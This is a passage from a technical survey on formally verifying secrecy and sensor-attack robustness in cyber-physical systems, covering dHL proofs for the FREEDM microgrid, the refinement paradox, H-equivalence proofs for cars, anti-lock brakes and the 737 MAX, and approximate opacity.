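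More recent work varies the attacker and the measure of harm. Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems*, derive optimal attacks in continuous time, including attacks that adapt to noisy observations. *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) measures detection by a divergence computed from the sensor readings and disruption by another computed from the distribution of the plant's states, which allows for harm that barely shows in the readings. But the second divergence measures how unusual the plant's behaviour has become, not how dangerous it is. A harmless rise of a centimetre would produce a large divergence in a tank whose level normally varies by a millimetre, while a tank whose level normally varies by a metre could overflow with a much smaller divergence.

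## Nondeducibility proofs for a power grid model, 2018

Models of control software often leave choices open, such as which of two permitted actions to take, without assigning probabilities to them. Statistical divergences are undefined for such models, so Bohrer and Platzer used nondeducibility, which holds when an observer cannot rule out any possible value of the secret. Their logic, dHL, can be used to prove that a hybrid program satisfies or violates nondeducibility. They proved that one version of the FREEDM smart grid satisfies it and that another violates it.

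Bohrer presents the notion of information flow in *Hybrid, Dynamic Logic for Hybrid Systems Information Flow* as the first to account for hybrid dynamics. Prabhakar and Köpf had defined noninterference for hybrid programs five years earlier, but they did not analyse a particular system. Bohrer's new contribution was a proof about a specific model with both software and differential equations.

### Programs whose states have names

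dHL extends differential dynamic logic, or dL, a logic for proving facts about hybrid programs. The programs use seven operations:

| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | set x to the value of e |
| x := \* | set x to any value |
| ?φ | continue only if φ is true |
| {x′ = e & ψ} | follow the differential equation for any length of time while ψ is true |
| α; β | run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | run either α or β |
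| α\* | run α any number of times |

Bohrer and Platzer gave a small example in a talk about the logic. In each round, the controller of a diesel generator either switches it off or, if there is fuel, picks any power p up to a maximum. The fuel F then falls at rate p, and the energy E delivered to the grid rises at the same rate:

((p := 0 ∪ (p := \*; ?(F > 0 ∧ 0 ≤ p ≤ pmax))); {F′ = −p, E′ = p & F ≥ 0})\*

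In dL, [α]φ means that every run of α ends in a state where φ is true, and ⟨α⟩φ means that at least one run does. Because the plant may stop evolving at any time, a safety proof about end states also covers every moment in between.

These formulas have no direct way to compare the end of one run with the end of another. dHL therefore adds names for states, which it takes from hybrid logic. The word "hybrid" in that name has nothing to do with physics. A name s, used as a formula, is true only in the state s. The formula @s φ means that φ is true in s, and @s x is the value of x there. The formula ↓s φ gives the current state the name s and then evaluates φ. So @i ⟨α⟩ o means that α can get from state i to state o.

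Let R(i, j) mean that states i and j agree on everything the observer sees. A program α satisfies nondeducibility if, for all states i₁, i₂ and o₁,

@i₁ ⟨α⟩ o₁ ∧ R(i₁, i₂) → @i₂ ⟨α⟩ ↓o₂ R(o₁, o₂).

If two starting states look the same to the observer, then for every state the program can reach from one, it must be able to reach a state from the other that looks the same to the observer. The observer then cannot tell from the outcome which starting state was the real one.

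The generator fails this test if the observer sees only E. It can deliver 5 units of energy if it starts with 10 units of fuel but not if it starts with 1, so an observer who sees E rise by 5 knows that the tank held at least 5 units of fuel.

### Two transformers, two batteries and a main grid

FREEDM is a microgrid, which controls a local section of the power network and trades with the main grid around it. The model has two neighbouring transformers. Transformer i serves a household with demand dᵢ, receives renewable power rᵢ, and draws power pᵢ over the line it shares with its neighbour. It also has a battery with charge Bᵢ, between zero and Bmax. Its net demand is

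nᵢ = dᵢ − (rᵢ + pᵢ).

The value nᵢ is negative for a surplus and positive for a shortage. If one transformer has a surplus while the other's shortage exceeds a threshold, power migrates between them at a constant rate of change. Each battery stores any remaining surplus or covers any remaining shortage. When a battery cannot do so, the main grid does, and the controller adds nᵢ to the grid power g. The value of g is positive for power bought from the main grid and negative for power sold to it.

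Demand and renewable supply can take any nonnegative value at each controller step. The observer sees only the time t and the grid power g.

Bohrer and Platzer took the controller from a published description of FREEDM's algorithm and then wrote a repaired version:

| Situation | Published controller | Repaired controller |
|---|---|---|
| surplus, battery has room | stores it | stores it or sells it |
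| surplus, battery full | sells it | sells it |
| shortage, battery has charge | uses the battery | uses the battery or the grid |
| shortage, battery empty | uses the grid | uses the grid |

The published controller sells power only when a battery is full, so anyone who sees it start to sell knows that at least one battery is full. Bohrer and Platzer note that this could help an attacker, because a high charge is associated with thermal runaway, in which a battery overheats and may explode.

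Bohrer and Platzer write that a positive g reveals a full battery, but in their printed program it reveals an empty one. The run in their proof also leaves g at zero, because the full batteries cover the shortage. The leak is still real, and the proof works once a surplus replaces the shortage. In the version by Nguyen and colleagues, a rising g does point to a full battery, because they subtract the net demand where Bohrer and Platzer add it.

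With the sign corrected, the proof compares two starting states. Both have t = 0 and g = 0, so they look the same, but both batteries are full in one and half full in the other. In a run from the full state, each transformer has a surplus of 1, the controller runs once and the plant evolves for zero time, which gives t = 0 and g = −2.

The half-full state cannot lead to this result. A battery's charge takes time to change, so while t = 0, both batteries stay half full, however many times the controller runs. A half-full battery can both store a surplus and cover a shortage, so the controller never uses the grid and g stays at zero. The statement that both batteries are half full and g = 0 whenever t = 0 is an invariant, meaning that every pass through the loop preserves it, and one can prove it with the ordinary rules of dL.

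An earlier event model of FREEDM missed the leak because it left out how full the batteries are and how much power crosses to the main grid. Bohrer and Platzer present this failure as a reason to model continuous physics, but a model with those quantities and discrete time steps would also have revealed the leak. The plant evolves for zero time in their proof, so the differential equations play almost no part in it. Their better argument for continuous time is that nobody can be sure in advance that a given time step is short enough to reveal every leak an attacker could exploit.

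### Proving the repaired controller secure

The repaired controller may sell a surplus even when the battery has room, so a sale no longer proves that a battery is full. To prove nondeducibility, one has to take any run of the model and build a matching run from any other starting state that looks the same. Four rules, all derived from dHL's basic axioms, break this task into parts:

- For a loop, it is enough to match a single pass. If every pass from one of two related states has a matching pass from the other, and the two end in related states, then the same is true of any number of passes.
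- For a sequence α; β, one chooses a relation between the states halfway through. Matching runs of α must lead to states related in this way, and matching runs of β must lead from there to states that look the same.
- For a choice α ∪ β, it is enough to match each branch with itself.
- For a differential equation, one replaces the equation by its solution and gives the matching run the same duration, which the variable t records.

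The rule for differential equations requires a solution that can be expressed in dHL, whose terms contain only sums and products. The rule therefore works for FREEDM, where g changes at a constant rate between controller steps, but not for the two heated rooms, whose temperatures follow exponential curves.

The rule for choices does not help with the battery controller, because the matching run sometimes has to take a different branch from the original run. For example, if the original run stores a surplus in a half-full battery, a matching run that starts with a full battery cannot do the same. Choosing the right branch is the part of the proof that requires creativity.

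Bohrer and Platzer split each pass into the controller step and the plant's evolution. Their halfway relation requires the two runs to agree on t, g and the rate at which g is changing. If the runs agree on these when the plant starts to evolve, they agree on g throughout its evolution. For the controller step, Bohrer and Platzer distinguish four cases according to which transformers use the grid.

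Suppose only transformer 1 uses the grid, so that g = n₁. In the matching run, both transformers use the grid, transformer 1 has the same net demand as in the original run, and transformer 2 has a net demand of zero. Suitable values of demand and supply always exist. If p₁ + n₁ is positive, the household's demand can be p₁ + n₁ with no renewable supply, and if it is negative, the supply can be −(p₁ + n₁) with no demand. The matching run does not use the batteries, so their charge does not matter.

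The printed proof of this case has a gap. If power is migrating in the original run, transformer 1's net demand changes as the plant evolves, and so does g. In the matching run g stays constant, so the two runs do not satisfy the halfway relation. The theorem still holds, because the formula compares only end states. It can be proved with a matching run in which both transformers use the grid, their total net demand equals the original run's final g, and the plant evolves for the same length of time. This simpler construction covers all four cases and works for any number of transformers, but it requires that no battery starts with a negative charge, a condition missing from the printed theorem.

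The repaired model still leaks information to an observer who watches g continuously. Suppose one transformer has a shortage of 3 kilowatts and buys that power from the grid, while the other stores a surplus in its battery. As power migrates from one to the other, g falls steadily from 3 kilowatts. The observer can infer that only one transformer is using the grid, because if both were, the migration would cancel out of the total and g would stay constant. Since g is positive, that transformer has the shortage. The other must be storing its surplus, so its battery has room, and the two batteries cannot both be full.

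The theorem holds because two full batteries are compatible with any single reading of g at any time, though not with the steady fall in g. Bohrer and Platzer meant their result to cover attackers who observe physical values continuously, which would require a definition that compares whole runs. A controller that always put both transformers on the grid while power migrated would remove this leak.

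The definition also protects only the initial values of secrets. A household might most want to hide its demand, but the model picks a new value for demand at every controller step, so the formula does not cover it. For instance, if an observer knows that p₁ and p₂ are both zero, a purchase of 10 kilowatts from the grid reveals that the two households together need at least that much. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong point out in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs* that many definitions for ordinary software have the same limitation. Those definitions assume that a program receives all its secrets before it starts, but a web server or control program receives new ones as it runs.

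### What deduction costs and what it buys

dHL can express little that dL cannot. Any dHL formula about specific programs has an equivalent in dL, in which a full copy of the program's variables replaces each named state. In the worst case, this makes the formula longer in proportion to the square of its original length, because a formula with n variables and n named states needs n² copies.

The nondeducibility formula is easy to translate because it contains names for only four states. Proofs are harder because they repeatedly introduce names for new states. Most of dHL's axioms also contain placeholders for arbitrary formulas or programs, which have no finite translation because they might use any variables. Bohrer and Platzer add that working with copies, as in self-composition, can separate a statement from its counterpart in the other run, which makes a proof awkward for a person to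 follow.

The FREEDM proofs were written by hand. Bohrer and Platzer (2019), in *Toward Structured Proofs for Dynamic Logics*, brought named states to the theorem prover KeYmaera X with a proof language called Kaisar. They used it to verify a parachute and a ground robot, with names that refer to earlier moments of the same run. *Structural Information Flow* (2025) argues that hybrid logic is also the right foundation for information-flow type systems.

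Nguyen and colleagues give no measurements for their objection that the logic scales poorly to larger systems, but it is plausible because a person has to invent the halfway relation and the matching run. It is also easy to get a case wrong when no computer checks the proof, as the gap in the FREEDM proof shows.

Bohrer and Platzer say that their arguments depend on exactly what the program does and would not follow from simply checking which variables depend on which. FREEDM supports this, because both controllers add the secret net demand to g, so a dependency check that rejects the published version must also reject the repaired one. That rejection is correct if the goal is noninterference, since a change in demand changes g. But a designer who only wants to hide whether a battery is full can't use it to determine whether the repair worked.

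### How an implementation can bring the leak back

The repaired controller allows every choice the published one does, so every run of the leaking model is also a run of the secure model. The published controller is a refinement of the repaired one, meaning that it allows only some of its choices. Loos and Platzer's *Differential Refinement Logic* introduced a logic for proving such relations between hybrid systems. Refinement preserves safety but not always nondeducibility, as in Clarkson and Schneider's example of the secret bit.

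An engineer could easily repeat the mistake when implementing the repaired model. Selling power while a battery has room looks wasteful, so an efficient implementation would store surplus power whenever it could. This implementation would conform fully to the verified model and still leak information, just as the published algorithm does.

Security researchers have known about this problem, called the refinement paradox, since the 1980s. Bohrer and Platzer mention it in their talk and conclude that determinism helps attackers.

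The leak occurs because the controller's choice depends on the secret, not merely because the controller is deterministic. A controller that always used the grid and never the batteries would also be deterministic, but an observer could learn nothing about the batteries' charge from g.

Researchers have proposed several ways to make refinement safe:

- Mantel (2001), in *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement*, adjusts the refinement. In one example, two visible events and a secret one can each happen at most once, in any order. A designer then decides that the second visible event may happen only after one of the others. An observer who sees it happen first now knows that the secret event has occurred. Given the original security proof, Mantel's method either removes further behaviour until the system is secure again or keeps some of what the designer wanted to remove.
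- Morgan (2009), in *How to brew-up a refinement ordering*, changes what counts as a refinement. The implementation must leave the observer at least as ignorant as the specification did. The published FREEDM controller fails this requirement, because a sale that was compatible with any charge is now compatible only with a full battery.
- Van der Meyden and Zhang (2013), in *Information Flow in Systems with Schedulers*, study systems in which a scheduler decides who acts next. Of the versions of nondeducibility they consider, only those that hold even if the observer learns the schedule survive every refinement of the scheduler. A similar requirement for FREEDM would let the observer learn which branch the controller takes. The repaired model would fail it, because storing a surplus reveals that the battery has room.
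- Roscoe's observational determinism requires all runs with the same public inputs to look the same. Removing runs cannot violate this property. FREEDM violates it from the start, because g varies with demand.

These methods were designed for discrete systems, and even there the problem is not yet routine. In *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, Kammüller (2024) calls refining information-flow security an old and difficult task and builds on Morgan's solution.

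Bohrer and Platzer advise letting the implementation choose at random. They acknowledge that this usually makes a controller work less well, but they see one benefit of the proof as showing where random choice is unnecessary. For example, the part of the controller that moves power between transformers can remain deterministic.

### What an observer learns from probabilities

Randomness satisfies the formula however rarely the controller uses the extra option, but the observer may still learn a lot. Suppose a single house has a surplus, and its battery is full with probability 10 per cent. A full battery forces the controller to sell. If the battery has room, the controller sells anyway with probability q. By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees a sale should believe that the battery is full with probability

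0.1/(0.1 + 0.9q).

If q is 5 per cent, this probability is 69 per cent. If q is 50 per cent, it is only 18 per cent, but the controller then sells half of the surplus power it could have stored. Selling power leaves the battery's charge unchanged, so if the controller makes a new random choice at each step, the probability rises from 18 per cent after one sale to 47 per cent after three in a row and 99 per cent after ten. Only a controller that always sells reveals nothing, and it never stores surplus power in the battery.

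A possibilistic proof can therefore show that an attacker will never be certain, but it cannot rule out that the attacker will become nearly certain. Ruling that out requires a model with probabilities, to which a measure such as the divergence can be applied.

### Influence that reveals nothing

Suppose now that u is an untrusted command and p is a pressure that it must not affect. Consider the program

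p := u ∪ p := \*

which either sets the pressure to u or sets it to any value at all. If the observer sees only p, this program satisfies nondeducibility. Whatever pressure one value of u leads to, the program can reach the same pressure under any other value of u by taking the right-hand branch. So p reveals nothing certain about u. Yet whenever the program takes the left-hand branch, u determines p completely.

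O'Neill and colleagues discuss a program by Wittbold and Johnson in which a secret user controls every bit that an observer receives. Like a one-time pad, the program XORs each bit the user enters with a random bit, but the user sees the random bit first. To send a 1, the user enters the opposite of the random bit, and to send a 0, the user enters the random bit itself. Even so, no output reveals what the user typed.

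*A probabilistic approach to information hiding* compares such a user to a mole, who leaks information through a code agreed with the observer. O'Neill and colleagues respond by protecting the user's strategy rather than the inputs. The strategy is the rule by which the user chooses each input, based on what has happened so far.

A feedback controller is often in the same position as this user, because it measures a disturbance before setting its command. Suppose a heater adds u to a room's rate of warming and an unpredictable draught adds q. A controller that measures q can set u = v − q to make the total equal any value v. As in the two rooms with unpredictable heating, someone who sees only the temperature can't deduce u, but the controller determines how the temperature changes.

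In *Secure Typed Languages*, Meyers (2019) nevertheless considers the possibilistic definition good enough for integrity. A reasonable argument for this view is that, if the definition holds, an untrusted input cannot make any new outcome possible. A safety limit on p that holds for one value of u therefore holds for all values, and a designer who has already proved the limit may need nothing more.

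But confinement requires more than that. In the program above, every pressure is possible whatever u is, so the guarantee rules out none of them. The right-hand branch might represent a fault that occurs once in ten years, while an attacker who controls u could produce the same dangerous pressure every minute. If an implementation drops the right-hand branch, only p := u remains.

Comparing two runs that make the same choices does detect the influence, because the runs end with different pressures when both take the left-hand branch. Xiang and colleagues used this kind of comparison in KeYmaera X for cars with corrupted sensors.

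## Proofs that a corrupted sensor cannot change protected state, 2021

Xiang and colleagues treated a corrupted sensor as the source of information flow and studied how it can affect a vehicle. Their work comes closer than any other on hybrid systems to an integrity guarantee that covers the plant as well as the software.

### An attack as a change to the program

In the car model, the instruction v_s := v_p copies the physical speed into the sensed speed. An attack on a set of sensors replaces every assignment to those sensors with an arbitrary one, here v_s := \*. Everything else, including the plant, stays the same, so a false reading can affect the physical world only through the controller's response.

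In the model, the attacker has full knowledge of the system and can choose a new false sensor value in every cycle, so a proof against this attacker also covers a broken sensor. The model leaves out how the attacker gains access to the sensor.

A false speed reading is enough to crash the car that must stop before an obstacle. Suppose the car is 41 metres from the obstacle and moving at 20 metres per second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared or accelerate at 2, and the controller acts at least every tenth of a second. Stopping takes 40 metres, so a controller with a correct reading has to brake. If the sensor reports a speed of zero, the controller may accelerate. A tenth of a second later, the car is 39 metres from the obstacle and needs 40.8 metres to stop.

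### Robust safety

Let P be the original program and Q the attacked one. P is safe if φ → [P]ψ holds, where φ describes the permitted starting states and ψ is the safety condition. P is robustly safe if

P is safe implies Q is safe.

This separates the effect of the attack from whether the system was safe in the first place. If an aircraft's dynamics are too complicated for a safety proof, its maker might rely on flight tests for the safety of the original design and still prove that a corrupted sensor makes no difference. The drawback is that a system already unsafe without an attack counts as robustly safe against every attack.

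The car with one speed sensor is not robustly safe. Xiang and colleagues add two more speed sensors and a vote:

if s₁ = s₂ or s₁ = s₃ then v_s := s₁ else v_s := s₂

If at most one sensor is corrupted, the vote always returns the true speed. A corrupted s₁ either matches neither s₂ nor s₃, in which case the vote returns s₂, or happens to be correct. If s₂ or s₃ is corrupted, s₁ still matches the other. The car with the vote is therefore robustly safe against an attack on any one speed sensor.

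A designer may also want certain variables to be unaffected by an attack, whether or not a change would be dangerous. Xiang and colleagues call this robustness of high-integrity state. For example, a false reading from a car's cabin thermometer must not affect the car's speed.

### A matching run, cycle by cycle

Both properties can be proved with one relation between programs, called H-equivalence, where H is the set of protected variables. Two states ω and ν are H-equivalent, written ω ≈ ν, if every variable in H has the same value in both. Two looping programs α\* and β\* are H-equivalent if, for every n and every sequence of states

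ω₀, ω₁, …, ωₙ

in which each state leads to the next by one pass of α, there is a sequence

ν₀, ν₁, …, νₙ

in which each state leads to the next by one pass of β, and

ωᵢ ≈ νᵢ for i = 0, 1, …, n.

The same must hold with α and β exchanged, so every run of either program must have a matching run of the other that agrees with it on H at the start and at the end of every control cycle. The two runs have the same number of cycles because the attack is assumed not to change how often the controller acts.

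Robustness of high-integrity state means that P and Q are H-equivalent. This implies robust safety if H contains every variable in φ and ψ. If a run of the attacked system Q started in a permitted state and ended in an unsafe one, the matching run of P would do the same, so P would not be safe.

The converse is false. In one of the paper's examples, each pass sets `b` to 1 and copies `b` into `a`. An attack on `a` cannot make `b` negative, so a safety condition on `b` alone is not at risk, but `a` has different values in the attacked and original programs.

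H has to be chosen carefully, because the matching run may start with different values of any variable outside H. Suppose H contains the car's speed but not its distance from the obstacle, and the attacker controls the speed sensor. If a false reading makes the car accelerate when it is too close to the obstacle, the original car always has a matching run that starts much farther away, where accelerating is allowed. The speeds agree in every cycle, so the car's speed is robust by this definition, even though the attack makes the car crash. Adding the distance to H removes the problem.

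H-equivalence also shares a weakness with nondeducibility, since it requires only that a matching run exist. Suppose the car brakes whenever the cabin thermometer reads above 60 degrees, as a precaution against fire. A false reading then stops the car. But the model always allows braking, so the original car has a run in which it brakes at the same moment for no particular reason. The programs are therefore H-equivalent for speed and distance, even though the attacker can stop the car at will. This does not undermine a safety proof, which already covers every permitted choice, but a designer who says that the thermometer has no effect on speed means to rule out such an attack.

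### Proving equivalence one component at a time

Xiang and colleagues give two ways to prove H-equivalence. The simpler one breaks the programs into parts, using five rules:

- Every program is H-equivalent to itself.
- Programs that are equivalent for one set of variables are equivalent for any smaller set.
- Variables that neither program mentions can be added to H.
- If A is equivalent to B, and C to D, then A; C is equivalent to B; D, provided that H contains every variable whose value C or D reads.
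- If A is equivalent to B, and H contains every variable whose value A or B reads, then A\* is equivalent to B\*.

In the car with three speed sensors, the attack changes only the voting step. That step ends with v_s = v_p whether or not the attack occurs, so its two versions are equivalent for those two variables. The rest of the cycle is the same program with and without the attack. The rules then extend the equivalence to the whole cycle and to any number of cycles, and robust safety follows.

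The condition on the fourth rule determines where this method works. The plant reads the actuator commands, so H must contain them. If the controller issues the same commands with and without the attack, the plant evolves in the same way whatever its equations are, so the proof doesn't need them. But the controller must prevent the attack from affecting any actuator command. The method therefore cannot handle the car with the cabin thermometer, where a false temperature changes the heater command.

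The vote assumes perfect sensors. Two real sensors almost never give exactly the same number, so s₁ would match neither of the others and the vote would almost always return s₂. An attacker who controlled that sensor would control the result. Taking the median of the three readings avoids this, because the median always lies between the two honest readings. If an honest reading can be anywhere within δ of the true speed, the median under attack also stays within δ, and in some run of the original car all three sensors give that same value, so the two cars are again equivalent. The attacker could still keep the error close to δ all the time, which honest noise would rarely do.

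### Two cars in one program

The second method adapts self-composition. For an ordinary deterministic program, the two renamed copies can run one after the other. In a hybrid program this would fail even without an attack, because one copy might brake while the other accelerated, or one plant might evolve for 0.02 seconds and the other for 0.08.

Xiang and colleagues therefore build an interleaved composition. They first move every trusted choice to the start of the cycle and store it in a variable c. The choice between accelerating and braking becomes "if c then accelerate else brake". They then rename every variable that the second copy can change, while constants such as the strength of the brakes stay common to both. One cycle of the combined program is

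c := \*; ctrl; c₁ := c; ctrl₁; {x′ = θ, x₁′ = θ₁ & χ ∧ χ₁}

where ctrl₁ is the attacked controller, and χ and χ₁ are the conditions under which the two plants may evolve. The controllers can run in sequence because they take no time and share no variables that either one changes. The plants run in parallel as one system of differential equations, so they always evolve for the same time. The instruction c₁ := c gives both controllers the same trusted choice.

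It remains to prove

E → [(the cycle above)\*]E,

where E says that the protected variables have the same values in both copies. This is an ordinary safety formula, so KeYmaera X can check the proof although it has no special support for comparing runs. A relational extension of dL by Kolčák and colleagues already had a proof rule for combining two sets of dynamics, but according to Xiang and colleagues it could not directly express the requirement that both runs make the same choices.

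The proof on the combined program fails for the car that brakes when the cabin seems hot. If c tells both copies to accelerate, a false reading makes only the attacked copy brake, and E fails. The method thus proves more than H-equivalence requires, and this extra strength matters for confinement.

Whether the two runs being compared should share a decision depends on which choices the modeller trusts. If a human driver decides when to brake, the runs should share that decision, because the question is how a bad thermometer affects a car that is driven the same way. If software decides, sharing the decision assumes that the thermometer cannot affect what the software does. Xiang and colleagues say that a model of such software has to specify how it chooses between accelerating and braking.

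### The car with a cabin thermometer

In this model, the thermostat compares the sensed cabin temperature with a target T. It sets the cabin's rate of temperature change, w, to −1 if the reading is above T and to 1 if it is below, and leaves w alone if they are equal. Writing T_p for the physical cabin temperature, the plant is

d_p′ = −v_p, v_p′ = a, T_p′ = w, t′ = 1.

The attacker controls the thermometer. Only the speed needs protection, but E also includes the distance to the obstacle, because the controller uses the distance to decide whether the car may accelerate.

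If both copies start a cycle with the same speed and distance, they read the same values and receive the same choice, so a = a₁. While the plants evolve, the difference in speed changes at the rate a − a₁, and the difference in distance changes at the rate v_{p1} − v_p. Both rates are zero, so E still holds at the end of the cycle. Xiang and colleagues proved this in KeYmaera X, so the thermometer cannot affect the car's speed or position in this model, whatever it reads.

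The proof succeeds because neither the heater command nor the temperature appears in any test or equation in the model that affects a, v_p or d_p. A dependency graph would have been enough to establish this result. In an electric car, however, the heater and the motor draw on the same battery. If heating lowered the acceleration by 0.05 metres per second squared, a false cold reading that kept the heater on for ten seconds would make the car half a metre per second slower, and E would fail.

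### Anti-lock brakes

The first of the three case studies is based on a real attack. Earlier researchers had placed a thin electromagnetic device near a car's wheel-speed sensor, where it cancelled the true magnetic signal and injected a false one.

Anti-lock brakes prevent a wheel from locking so that the tyre keeps its grip on the road. The model has one wheel of radius R turning at speed ω on a car moving at speed v. The wheel's slip, (v − ωR)/v, is 0 when it rolls freely and 1 when it is locked. The controller calculates the slip from the sensed speeds, compares it with a reference value, and switches the full braking torque on or off. Friction with the road depends on the true slip through an exponential formula. The safety condition is that ω stays at 1 or more while v is above 25.

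Xiang and colleagues add two wheel sensors and the same vote as before, and prove by decomposition that the brakes are robustly safe if at most one of the three sensors is corrupted. The proof does not use the friction formula. It assumes that an attacker can corrupt only one sensor, which is doubtful for a magnetic attack if all three sit beside the same wheel.

The printed model has two mistakes. It applies the brake when the slip is above the reference value and releases it when the slip is below, which is backwards. Its starting condition also allows a locked wheel at a speed of 100, which violates the safety condition before the controller acts. Because the model is unsafe, even the single-sensor version is robustly safe by definition, although Xiang and colleagues present it as an example that is not. The proof for three sensors still holds despite both mistakes. It shows that the vote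 returns the true wheel speed, which is equally useful to a controller that brakes at the right times.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had new engines that tended to pitch its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was too high. Each plane had two sensors for this angle, but on many planes MCAS relied on only one. False readings from a failed sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly before two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

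Proving safety for an aircraft like this is beyond current methods, so the model leaves the flight dynamics, the internal logic of MCAS, the starting condition and the safety condition undefined. It specifies only how the two sensor readings are handled. In each cycle, the original design picks one reading and passes it to MCAS. Boeing's proposed fix compares the two, which the model represents by passing on an angle of zero if they differ. Xiang and colleagues use decomposition to conclude that the repaired system is robustly safe against an attack on either sensor.

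That conclusion does not follow from the model as printed. Even without an attack, the model allows one of the two sensors to give any reading in each cycle, presumably to represent a fault. With the comparison in place, MCAS then receives either the true angle or zero. But if an attacker controls the left sensor, then in a cycle where the right one is faulty, both can report 20 degrees when the true angle is 3. Because the readings agree, they pass the comparison, and MCAS receives an angle it could not have received without the attack.

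The proof still fails if the original model starts with two accurate sensors. Without an attack, MCAS would then always receive the true angle, but a false reading from one sensor could replace that angle with zero. The two programs are equivalent only if the original model may also pass on zero at any time.

This result is weaker but still useful, because an attacker who controls one sensor cannot trigger MCAS with a false angle. The attacker can still make MCAS receive zero, which presumably stops it from acting. Safety under attack then depends on whether the aircraft is safe when MCAS cuts out without warning. The abstract model cannot determine that, but flight tests could provide evidence.

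### A car with a shared bus

In the third case study, acceleration commands and thermostat commands travel over the same internal bus, which carries one message per cycle. One variable holds the value on the bus and another holds a header, which is 0 for acceleration and 1 for temperature. The driving controller first puts its acceleration value on the bus. The thermostat may replace that value with its own command and set the header to 1 only if the value equals the current acceleration. The receiver then reads the header and sends the value to the motor or the heater.

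The attacker again controls the cabin thermometer. Here a dependency graph would raise an alarm because it contains a path from the thermometer through the bus to the acceleration. Xiang and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that speed, distance and acceleration are still the same in both copies.

This is because the thermostat cannot use the bus when the driving controller requests a change in acceleration, so both copies receive the new value. Otherwise, the acceleration stays the same whichever message goes through, even if the two copies send different kinds of message in the same cycle.

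The proof therefore depends on the priority of acceleration messages. If the thermostat could use the bus first, a false temperature might delay a braking command by a cycle. The proof also covers influence in only one direction, from the temperature sensor to the car's speed. When the cabin is exactly at the target temperature, the program as printed can leave the acceleration value on the bus and label it as a thermostat command, so the heater receives the car's acceleration. This is a bug in the model, but it does not affect the car's speed.

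### What the combined program cannot compare

The self-composition method applies only to programs of the form (ctrl; plant)\*, and both copies must run the plant for the same amount of time in each cycle. It therefore excludes attacks that slow the controller down, and pairs of runs in which a false reading changes when the controller next acts. For example, if a thermostat acts when the cabin reaches 25 degrees, the combined plant would have to stop as soon as the cabin in either copy reached 25. The proof would not cover a run in which the other copy's plant continued past that point.

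The program must also be total on untrusted inputs, meaning that it can continue whatever values those inputs take. If one copy gets stuck, the combined program has no run, so a statement about all its runs does not cover that case.

For example, the proof succeeds for the attack on the speed sensor, even though the attacked car can crash into the obstacle. Suppose c selects acceleration for both copies. Each must first pass a test that there is room to stop. If the true speed fails the test and the false speed passes it, the original copy gets stuck and the combined program has no run. In all the remaining runs, both copies accelerate or both brake, so E holds.

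Xiang and colleagues describe a simple syntactic check that prevents this. The check first finds every variable that might depend on an untrusted sensor. None of these variables may appear in the condition under which the plant evolves. If one appears in a test, the alternatives must cover every case, as the thermostat's "above", "below" and "equal" do. The rewritten car fails the check because, once c has been chosen, "accelerate" has a test and no alternative.

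The check is stricter than the requirement formalised by Xiang and colleagues, which is only that some run exists from each starting state. The car always has such a run because it can brake. The soundness theorem, however, holds only if the program can continue for every value of the shared choices.

They argue that well-designed models will rarely break the requirement, because a controller with no response to some reading usually cannot be built. This is reasonable for finished controllers but less convincing for the loose models that designers verify first, where "accelerate if there is room" is a normal way to describe a permitted action.

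The framework covers sensor attacks, but Xiang and colleagues note that it could also handle actuator attacks, which would replace an actuator command with an arbitrary value.

### Later extensions

Assuming that an attacker can report any speed is often too pessimistic. In *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks*, Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues (2025) assume a limit on how far a reading can be from the true value and measure how much the attack reduces safety.

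Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues measure safety in two ways. Forward safety compares what the system guarantees with what the safety condition requires. For example, a car that only has to avoid touching an obstacle has some forward safety if it always stops at least 3 metres away. Backward safety compares the starting condition the designer specified with the weakest one that would have been enough to ensure safety. They measure robustness by how much of either kind of safety is lost under attack. To bound the loss, they use simulation distances, which measure how far the attacked system's behaviour can move from the original's. They express these distances as dL formulas, develop a proof system for them, and apply it to a car and a water tank.

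Suppose the speed sensor in the car from the start of this section can report a speed at most 1 metre per second too low. At 20 metres per second, the controller may then accelerate when the obstacle is only 38.8 metres away, leaving the car about 4 metres short of the distance it needs to stop. A designer who knows this can make the controller brake earlier, but no extra margin is enough if the error is unlimited. The 2025 work generalises robust safety in this way but not robustness of high-integrity state, so it does not bound how far a false temperature reading could change a car's speed.

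A different line of work proves the absence of influence from the structure of the program. Brieger, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Complete Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs*, extend dL to hybrid programs that run in parallel for the same length of time and exchange messages over channels. Their central axiom is

[α]ψ → [α ∥ β]ψ,

where α ∥ β means that α and β run in parallel. A safety proof for α alone remains valid when β is added, provided β has no influence on whether ψ is true. If the car and its cabin thermostat were two such programs with no messages between them, the car's safety proof would hold whatever the thermostat did, and no one would need to compare two runs.

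The axiom is easy to use because parallel programs may not share state. Neither program can read a variable that the other changes, so they can influence each other only through messages. Two heated rooms separated by a wall cannot be split into parallel programs, because each room's temperature appears in the other's differential equation.

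## Approximate secrecy and certificates over pairs of trajectories, 2019–2026

When two components share a plant, proving how they influence each other requires comparing runs of the plant itself. Control theorists developed ways to do this while studying opacity, which requires every secret run to have a non-secret run that looks the same. Researchers first studied opacity in systems with discrete states, so control theorists had to adapt it to plants with real-valued variables.

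### Secrecy from an imperfect sensor

Yin and Zamani (2019), in *On Approximate Opacity of Cyber-Physical Systems*, require the two runs to look similar instead of identical. Let y(x) be what the observer measures in state x. A system is δ-approximate initial-state opaque if, for every run x₀, x₁, …, xₙ from a secret starting state, there is a run x̂₀, x̂₁, …, x̂ₙ from a non-secret starting state with

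|y(xᵢ) − y(x̂ᵢ)| ≤ δ for i = 0, 1, …, n.

An observer whose sensor cannot distinguish values within δ of each other can then never be sure that the system started in a secret state. The two runs may have different inputs, because the definition assumes that the observer does not see the inputs. If the observer does see them, the modeller can include them in y. Yin and Zamani define similar properties for secrets about the current state and the state at any past moment.

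Setting δ to zero gives ordinary opacity, which assumes that the observer can tell any two readings apart, however close. This assumption is reasonable for discrete events but not for temperatures or speeds. If the sensor measures every variable of the plant, ordinary opacity always fails, even if the sensor is so coarse that the observer learns nothing useful.

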